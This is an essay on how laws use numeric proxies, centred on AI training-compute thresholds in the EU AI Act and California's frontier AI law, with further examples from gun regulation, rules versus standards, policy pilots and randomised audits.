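Some laws use a number as their proxy, which makes it easier to count the cases they cover. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the restrictions applied to any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that limit, so the government raised it six times, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then people could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so raising the limit could no longer fix the problem. The government still kept this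 kind of limit until 2006.

Lawmakers now apply a similar idea to AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The Commission's concerns include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The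 Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and amendments that took effect a week earlier left the Act's core requirements unchanged (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*).

Among US state laws, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has a more concrete purpose. It addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it applies to about five to eight companies. A federal order used the same compute threshold, but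 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked.

### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it can't confidently place below that level. The list ends around the middle of 2025, so the current number must be higher. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵, could easily be below 10²⁵ FLOP.

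Sources disagree on whether any model exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Brookings reports that none does, but Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, more speculatively, that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch seems more likely to be right, because its Grok-3 estimate is one of its high-precision ones. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and between about 10 and 80 in its other scenarios.

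The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the developer made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them as two. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk. A complete list would remove much of this guesswork.

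### Which of them should be there?

Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise it to 10²⁶ because the current one also catches earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk. If we accept their purpose, we can count some of the errors. At most 20 of Epoch's 33 models can be in the top 20, so at least 13 (39%) are false positives. If only the top 10 matter, at least 23 (70%) are false positives.

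Yet the false-positive rate is under 1% in both cases, because Epoch's full database contains more than 3,700 models and nearly all of them are below the threshold. This is the speed-limit problem in a more extreme form. For a regulator with few staff, the share of covered models that don't need attention is the more useful figure.

The same list has different errors if the rule has a different purpose. If the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models, GPT-4, which Epoch estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a false positive because it is no longer one of them. California's definition suggests a different aim, to cover every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Newer models don't make GPT-4 any less able to help an attacker, although society may have become better at defending itself. Deciding whether GPT-4 belongs on the list for this purpose would require testing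 what it can do and judging how much harm could follow. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood.

There is even less evidence about capable models below the threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of developers getting similar capabilities from less compute. This doesn't show that the models were dangerous, so we can't calculate a false-negative rate from it.

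The AI Act doesn't rely on the threshold alone. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues therefore argue that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper because computing costs less and training methods improve. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing brings more models over a fixed compute threshold, while better methods allow more capable models to stay below it. The threshold can therefore become both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive.

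Suppose training a model that can plan a serious cyberattack takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, and better methods divide this by three each year. In two years about 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, so a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall ninefold. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise about 20-fold over the same two years. The two purposes would then require thresholds that differ by a factor of about 180.

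At that rate, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ offsets only about a year and a half of growth, which is why Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing it twice a year. But growth isn't guaranteed. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to Epoch figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so a ranking by pretraining compute would put it below the older model. The EU's measure also includes later stages of training, so the difference in total compute may be smaller.

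Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes it harder to decide what to count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the smaller model can keep much of the larger one's performance without a comparable training run. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 2 × 10²⁴ to generate examples with it, and trains a small model on those examples with 3 × 10²⁴. The small model is below the EU threshold if we count only its own training, or its training plus the generation of the examples, but above it if we also count the large model's training.

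Similar choices arise when a developer combines several models into one system. If ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be 10²⁶, counting all of them, or 10²⁵, counting only the largest. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest because that is simpler, but admit that a developer could use this to hide compute.

A model can also do more computation each time someone uses it, for instance by reasoning longer or by writing many answers and choosing the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation at run time. None of the thresholds Ansari lists includes this run-time computation, and California's is also based on training alone. Erben and colleagues leave it out because it mostly happens after the developer releases the model.

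*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute, with a weight on each. If the weights are equal, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10¹⁵ per answer scores the same as one trained with 10²⁶ that uses 10¹³, since 24 + 15 and 26 + 13 are both 39. Regulators would need performance data to choose the weights. Run-time compute also depends on the user, so the same model could be below the legal threshold on a quick setting and above it on a slow one.

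### The data regulators would need

Training compute itself is fairly easy to check. One method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Another method multiplies the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens and by six. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, so they suggest asking providers for both figures.

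Regulators should also expect developers to design models around the threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to meet the rules and sold them there as the A800 and H800, until the government extended the restrictions a year later. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10²⁵ FLOP. The bunching test used on ambulance times would be hard to apply here, because there are only a few dozen models and outsiders know their compute only roughly. Regulators would need exact figures from many providers, including those below the threshold.

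The EU has some of the powers this requires. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document its training compute, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives 10²³ FLOP as the level at which a model can count as general-purpose. The Commission can demand documents from these providers, and first used that power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It could also record each successful challenge by a provider as a false positive, and each designation of a model below the line as a false negative. Both counts would probably be too low, because some providers will find it easier to comply than to bring a challenge, and the Commission will designate only models it has reason to examine.

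False negatives are harder to count than false positives, because the law requires systemic-risk evaluations only for models it already classes as risky. Regulators would have to run the same tests on a random sample of the others. If there were 300 general-purpose models below the law's threshold and tests on a random 30 found nothing dangerous, as many as 27 of the 300 could still be dangerous at the usual 95% confidence level. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to find providers who under-report it. Those models would also be a sensible place to look for false negatives, but a sample chosen that way can't be used to estimate the overall rate without correction.

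The EU already collects data on the gap between cars' official and real emissions, but no meter can record whether an AI model is capable of contributing to 50 deaths. Someone has to decide which test results would place a model within the law's purpose. Regulators could publish the error rates for several such cut-offs, so that people who disagree about the purpose could each use the figures for the cut-off they favour.

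## What does not carry over from the mathematics to policy and law?

Publishing error rates for several cut-offs helps people who disagree about how much a law's purpose covers, but the formal models assume much more agreement. In these models, the regulator has one goal, measures it on one scale and pursues it through a proxy with a fixed meaning. The regulator also treats every gap between proxy and goal as a loss, can repeat the experiment, and may redesign the measure in any way that works. These assumptions are doubtful for policy targets and more doubtful for laws, though some of the models' conclusions hold without them.

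### Laws with several purposes

A statute is usually a compromise. One legislator may vote for a gun law to reduce murders, another to help the police, and a third in return for support on a farm bill. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) shows that rival schools of legal theory doubt that a legislature has any single intention. Textualists, who ask how a reasonable reader would understand the enacted words, doubt it, and so do leading purposivists, who read the words in light of the policy behind them. These purposivists presume that the legislators were reasonable people with reasonable purposes, without claiming to know what they actually had in mind.

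Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff and found that they consider committee reports at least as important as the text for understanding a bill. Manning replies that legislators still vote on the text. Someone therefore has to decide whether the report or the text counts as what Congress decided, because asking the drafters doesn't settle it.

This affects how we count a rule's errors. If a ban on vehicles in a park passed only because exempting motorcycles won over some councillors, then a motorcycle in the park isn't a false negative. As the Supreme Court put it in a 1987 case that Manning cites, "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". Anyone who counts errors against the main purpose alone will count every concession as a mistake.

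Still, nobody can read a statute without attributing some purpose to it. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to stop using the armed forces within 60 days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but everyone agrees that this doesn't count, because the law is plainly meant to stop presidents from fighting without approval. Doerfler considers legislative intent a useful fiction, and says we should pretend that the statute had a single author and ask what the text would tell us about that author's aims. Victoria Nourse's *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects this scepticism about intent, arguing that legislatures do make decisions and that the legislative context is evidence of what those decisions mean.

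An evaluator needs only purposes that people can reasonably attribute to the law, and can report a separate result for each. In the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Justice Gorsuch identified at least two for the Gun Control Act of 1968: keeping guns from criminals, through background checks, and helping the police trace guns used in crimes, through serial numbers and sales records. Police submitted about 1,600 "ghost guns", which have no serial number, for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, and the government reported that tracing their owners was almost always futile. This is evidence that the law was increasingly failing to help the police trace guns, though they may also have become more likely to submit ghost guns. It doesn't show how many of the buyers would have failed a background check.

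Combining goals into one measure works less well the more the goals conflict. Suppose two goals have a correlation of r across the available policies. If we divide each by its standard deviation and add them, the sum has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each, and no other measure does better on both. That correlation is 0.71 if the goals are unrelated and 0.5 if r is −0.5. With three goals and a correlation of −0.5 between every pair, the sum is constant, and no measure can correlate positively with all three. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns of this possibility and recommends structured discussion to find a compromise everyone can accept.

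Reporting a separate result for each purpose avoids forcing a compromise among them, but someone has to choose the purposes. An agency that chooses them after seeing the results can pick the ones that make it look good, so it should publish the list beforehand.

### Liberty, safety and cost

Even when people agree on the purposes, they may deny that any rate of exchange exists between them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Suppose a city sets its police a target for the number of people they search for knives, and that nothing else changes:

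| | Stabbings | People searched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 60 | 2,000 | £1.0m |
| First year | 50 | 5,000 | £1.2m |
| Third year | 52 | 9,000 | £1.5m |

The third year is worse than the first in every column, so we can call it worse overall without weighing liberty against safety. If the council has ruled that 6,000 searches is the most it will tolerate, the third year also exceeds that limit. Comparing the first year with the period before the target is harder. An evaluator can report that each stabbing prevented came with 300 more searches and £20,000 of extra cost, but not whether that was worth it.

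People who refuse to make any trade-offs between values can lose their grounds for criticising an outcome. In Neth's example, maximising happiness alone drives beauty to zero. Every other feasible state has less happiness, so we can't call this outcome a mistake without some way to compare the two. We need at least a threshold, such as a minimum amount of beauty, or a judgement that no gain in happiness could make up for having no beauty.

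Neth's Actual Balance condition requires only a judgement like "searching everyone every day would be intolerable". People may agree on that even if they can't agree how many searches are worth one stabbing. But proxy loss as a single number doesn't carry over to policy and law, and neither do the ratios that compare losses in different domains.

### When the rule itself moves

In the models, the proxy stays fixed while people respond to it. But officials and courts reinterpret a legal rule as new cases arise, so its scope can change even if the legislature doesn't amend it.

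Since 1934 US law has restricted machine guns, which it defines as weapons that automatically fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. The recoil and the shooter's forward push repeatedly bump the trigger against a stationary finger. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 60 for an ordinary person using an unmodified AR-15 and 700 to 950 for the army's M16. In 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas. The federal firearms agency (ATF) had maintained for almost a decade that such rifles weren't machine guns, but it reclassified them after the shooting.

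In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the reclassification six to three. The majority reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. Justice Alito agreed, but accepted that the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between the two kinds of weapon. On that view, the law is under-inclusive and Congress is responsible for repairing it. Justice Sotomayor's dissent also started from the text, reading a "function of the trigger" as the shooter's act of starting to fire. It also appealed to the law's purpose, objecting that the majority's reading would let manufacturers and gun users circumvent the law.

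A year later, in *VanDerStok*, the Court accepted a broader reading. It voted seven to two to uphold a 2022 ATF rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms. One such kit takes about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The decision brought the law closer to its purpose, but the justices based it on the statute's text, which covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. They did not decide whether the text also covers kits that take much more work.

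The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concludes that statutory text was decisive in both cases, and notes that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Reinterpreting a law is therefore unlike refitting a credit formula, which a lender does to reduce error, because a court may adopt a reading even if it recognises that the reading leaves a gap.

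When the interpretation of a rule changes, evaluators should measure divergence under both the old reading and the new one. Suppose a law is meant to cover all fast-firing weapons, and in its first year it covers 900 of the 1,000 sold, missing 10%. Five years later, sellers have redesigned their products and sales have risen to 2,000. Under the old reading, the law still covers only 900 weapons, so it misses 55%. A court then adopts a broader reading that covers another 800, which cuts the share missed to 15%. Comparing only the 10% with the 15% would hide both the large gap that the sellers opened and the court's success in closing most of it.

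### Why lawmakers accept a crude rule

In the models, the ideal amount of divergence is zero, but lawmakers often have good reasons to accept some. A common reason is that people need to know what the law requires of them. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer considers arguments about certainty and predictability often overstated, and puts more weight on how rules allocate power. A posted speed limit, for example, restricts what a police officer may decide.

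That limit can reduce errors even if officers are good judges. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 100 of 1,000 cases, and officers may set it aside whenever they disagree with it. They correct 80 of the 100 errors but wrongly depart from the rule in 10% of the other 900 cases, which adds 90 errors and raises the total to 110.

If officers may depart from the rule only when its result is clearly wrong, they might correct only 40 errors but add just nine, for a total of 69. Schauer thinks the legal systems we know best work roughly like this, with rules that have presumptive but not conclusive force.

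An error count also leaves out who bears the errors. A speed limit of 55 treats everyone driving at 60 alike, and they can all avoid a fine by slowing down. If officers decide case by case, the same number of errors might fall mainly on young drivers or one ethnic group, who may have no way to avoid them.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, adds an argument from cost. Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content a court decides afterwards. Rules tend to cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and each person it affects spends £10 finding out what it requires. A standard costs £100,000 to write, but each person needs £60 of legal advice. The rule is cheaper once it affects more than 18,000 people. If the rule also causes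 an average loss of £20 per person because it fits some cases badly, the threshold rises to 30,000, so a rule is still the better choice for millions of drivers.

People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A driving standard that serves its purpose perfectly when a judge applies it may still guide drivers badly, because they have to guess what the judge would think.

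Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can set different speed limits for rain, darkness and lorries, while a court applying a standard may look at only one or two facts. Some of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules therefore comes from the rules being simple.

### One law and no control group

A law usually takes effect for everyone on the same date, which leaves an evaluator with no control group. Staggered adoption can provide one temporarily. Suppose a ministry introduces a school target in 20 districts, chosen by lot, and in another 20 two years later. In those two years, the average score on an audit test falls from 50 to 47 in the early districts and from 50 to 49 in the others. Since scores fell by 1 point without the target, its estimated effect is −2 points, not −3. The districts are chosen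 by lot because those that volunteer to go first may differ from the rest. The comparison ends when the second group adopts the target, so it will miss any gaming that takes longer than two years to develop.

Forty districts may also be too few. If changes in district scores have a standard deviation of 4, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3, and an effect of −2 could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 63 districts in each group. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the 2023 paper, suggests randomly assigning different measures to different groups. This would also let evaluators compare the measures, but it would divide the same districts into smaller groups.

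Pilots raise further problems when the policy is a law. A ministry can give two hospitals different targets, but it is harder to defend imprisoning people in one town for something that is legal in the next. People can also cross the boundary to avoid the law. If a local ban cuts sales of gun kits by 100 but shops just outside the area sell 60 more, comparing the two areas would put the reduction at 160, when total sales fell by only 40.

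A legislature can also write a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Evaluators then have a deadline and a reason to collect data before the law starts. If the law lapses and the changes reverse, that would be further evidence that the law had caused them. But a sunset clause doesn't create a control group, and people who know when the review is due can behave well for it, much as the job-training centres timed their reports. Checking on random dates would help with this too.

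### Secret, random and after-the-fact measures

Manheim describes diversification, which means using several measures, as one of several ways to make gaming harder. A school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic has no incentive to teach art or science, so adding even a rough measure of those subjects would help. But adding tests doesn't help if pupils can cheat on all of them.

A manager can also keep the measure secret, choose among measures at random, or set the weights after the work is done. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal well enough to pursue it, and it becomes less effective as they see what gets rewarded. Setting the weights afterwards can lead to favouritism, so Manheim recommends leaving only part of the measure undecided and having someone who isn't directly involved decide it.

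Replacing "as much as possible" with a limit can reduce the pressure, but limits become targets too. Manheim reports that after regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it helps to keep people uncertain. Bentham had already argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. In the model, an employee has two tasks and finds one easier. The employer wants balanced effort but doesn't know which task the employee finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no scheme with fixed, announced rates of pay for each task will get both types of employee to work on both tasks, and that offering a menu of such schemes doesn't help.

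Suppose a teacher has ten hours, each of which adds one mark in either mathematics or reading. If every mark pays £10, a teacher who finds mathematics slightly easier will spend all ten hours on it. The school could instead announce that it will pay £20 a mark in only one subject, chosen by a coin toss at the end of term. Ten hours of mathematics would then earn £200 or nothing, while five hours of each would earn a guaranteed £100. A teacher who dislikes risk will move towards an even split. A teacher who spends six hours on one subject and four on the other will earn £120 or £80, and may want higher average pay to accept that uncertainty.

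A teacher who doesn't mind risk will still spend all ten hours on mathematics. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme always does better than the coin toss if employees care too little about risk to work on both tasks, if the employer already knows which task employees prefer, or if balance between the tasks matters too little. The coin toss can do better when employees only slightly prefer one task. A large company facing a fine that is tiny compared with its profits may be nearly indifferent to the risk, so uncertainty may do little to stop it from gaming a regulation.

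A firm can use any of these methods to set bonuses, but a legislature has less freedom. People need to be able to find out what the law requires before they act, so secret laws and retroactive punishments are unfair even if they prevent gaming. Even reinterpreting an existing law can raise this objection. *Cargill v. Garland*, a commentary from the conservative Federalist Society, complains that reclassifying bump stocks effectively made millions of Americans criminals retroactively. Manheim acknowledges that the law sometimes requires transparency, and that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than private firms.

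Policymakers can still get much of the benefit of unpredictability by making the duty public and randomizing only the checks. Tax inspectors can choose at random which returns to audit, because this doesn't change how much tax anyone owes. Setting penalties at random would be much harder to justify, since two people who had done the same thing could receive different punishments.

Legal standards are already partly specified after the fact. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards reduce the gaming of tax rules and contracts. Drivers who know a court will ask whether they took reasonable care can usually guess what it will consider. The harder it is to guess what a court will consider, the more a standard resembles a secret law.

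### What more data would not settle

With more districts, longer records and random audits, evaluators could estimate the effects of many laws that they can't assess today. No amount of data would determine which purposes to count, how many searches are justified to prevent one stabbing, or how much precision a rule should give up for the sake of equal treatment. Evaluators can only state their choices and show how different ones would change the result. Court records can show how judges have interpreted a term, but not whether they should interpret it by the law's text or its purpose.

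Those choices are easier to make for management targets. An employer can settle on one goal, try different measures in different offices and drop a measure that works badly after a year. Employees who dislike the terms can negotiate or leave. Citizens can't opt out of a criminal law, so they have a stronger claim to clear notice and equal treatment than employees do.

The same measure can be a management target for some people and work like a law for others. The Texas school test was a target for teachers, but it also decided whether pupils could graduate. The state could reasonably have surprised schools with unfamiliar audit questions, but denying a pupil a diploma over a kind of question that nobody had taught would be much harder to defend. Texas could have avoided this conflict by mixing in audit questions that pupils couldn't identify and not counting those questions in pupils' scores.
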